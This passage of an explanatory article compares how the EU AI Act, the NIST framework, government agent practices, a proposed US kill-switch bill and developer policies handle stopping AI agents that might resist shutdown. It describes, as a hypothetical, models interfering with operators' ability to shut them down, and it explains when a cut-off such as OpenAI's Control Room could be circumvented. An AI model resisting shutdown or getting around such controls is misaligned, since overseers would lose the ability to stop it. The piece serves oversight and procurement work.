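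More detailed requirements may come from technical standards, which the EU's standards bodies are still writing. A standard could define "safe state" in terms a tester can measure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes references to the standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding obligations.

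NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends in general terms that organisations have and apply mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. It does not specify how to test these mechanisms, and it does not consider whether the system might resist them.

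The October practices go further. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they call for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly, and for controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They also call for operators to check that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. Of the government documents here, the practices come closest to requiring a stop that works on an agent that resists it. But they are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents.

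IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to halt them. None of these documents has an equivalent of section 25.1329(b) of the US aviation rules, which requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage on command.

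Developers' own commitments more directly address agents that may refuse to yield. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks from its models, to cover models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The framework sets capability levels at which a model could begin to undermine human control, and proposes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as one response. This commits the company to look for models that could resist, but it does not prescribe a drill or set a maximum time for a model to release control.

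OpenAI designed Control Room to stop a job without relying on the job's own code. If Control Room is unavailable, the inference engine denies all requests, so an agent that disabled Control Room would lose access to the model. In principle, the system could stop further output from an agent that resists, provided the agent can't alter the inference engine or reach a model elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in October that its alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own", so its customers have good reason to test a stop that doesn't rely on that training.

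A company that buys an agent can ask for more than any of these documents requires. Its contract could specify a maximum release time for the whole group, the conditions and number of trials behind any claimed refusal rate, and a test of the cut-off against an agent told to resist. It could also require the supplier to repeat the tests before each change to the model, because earlier results may not hold for the new version.
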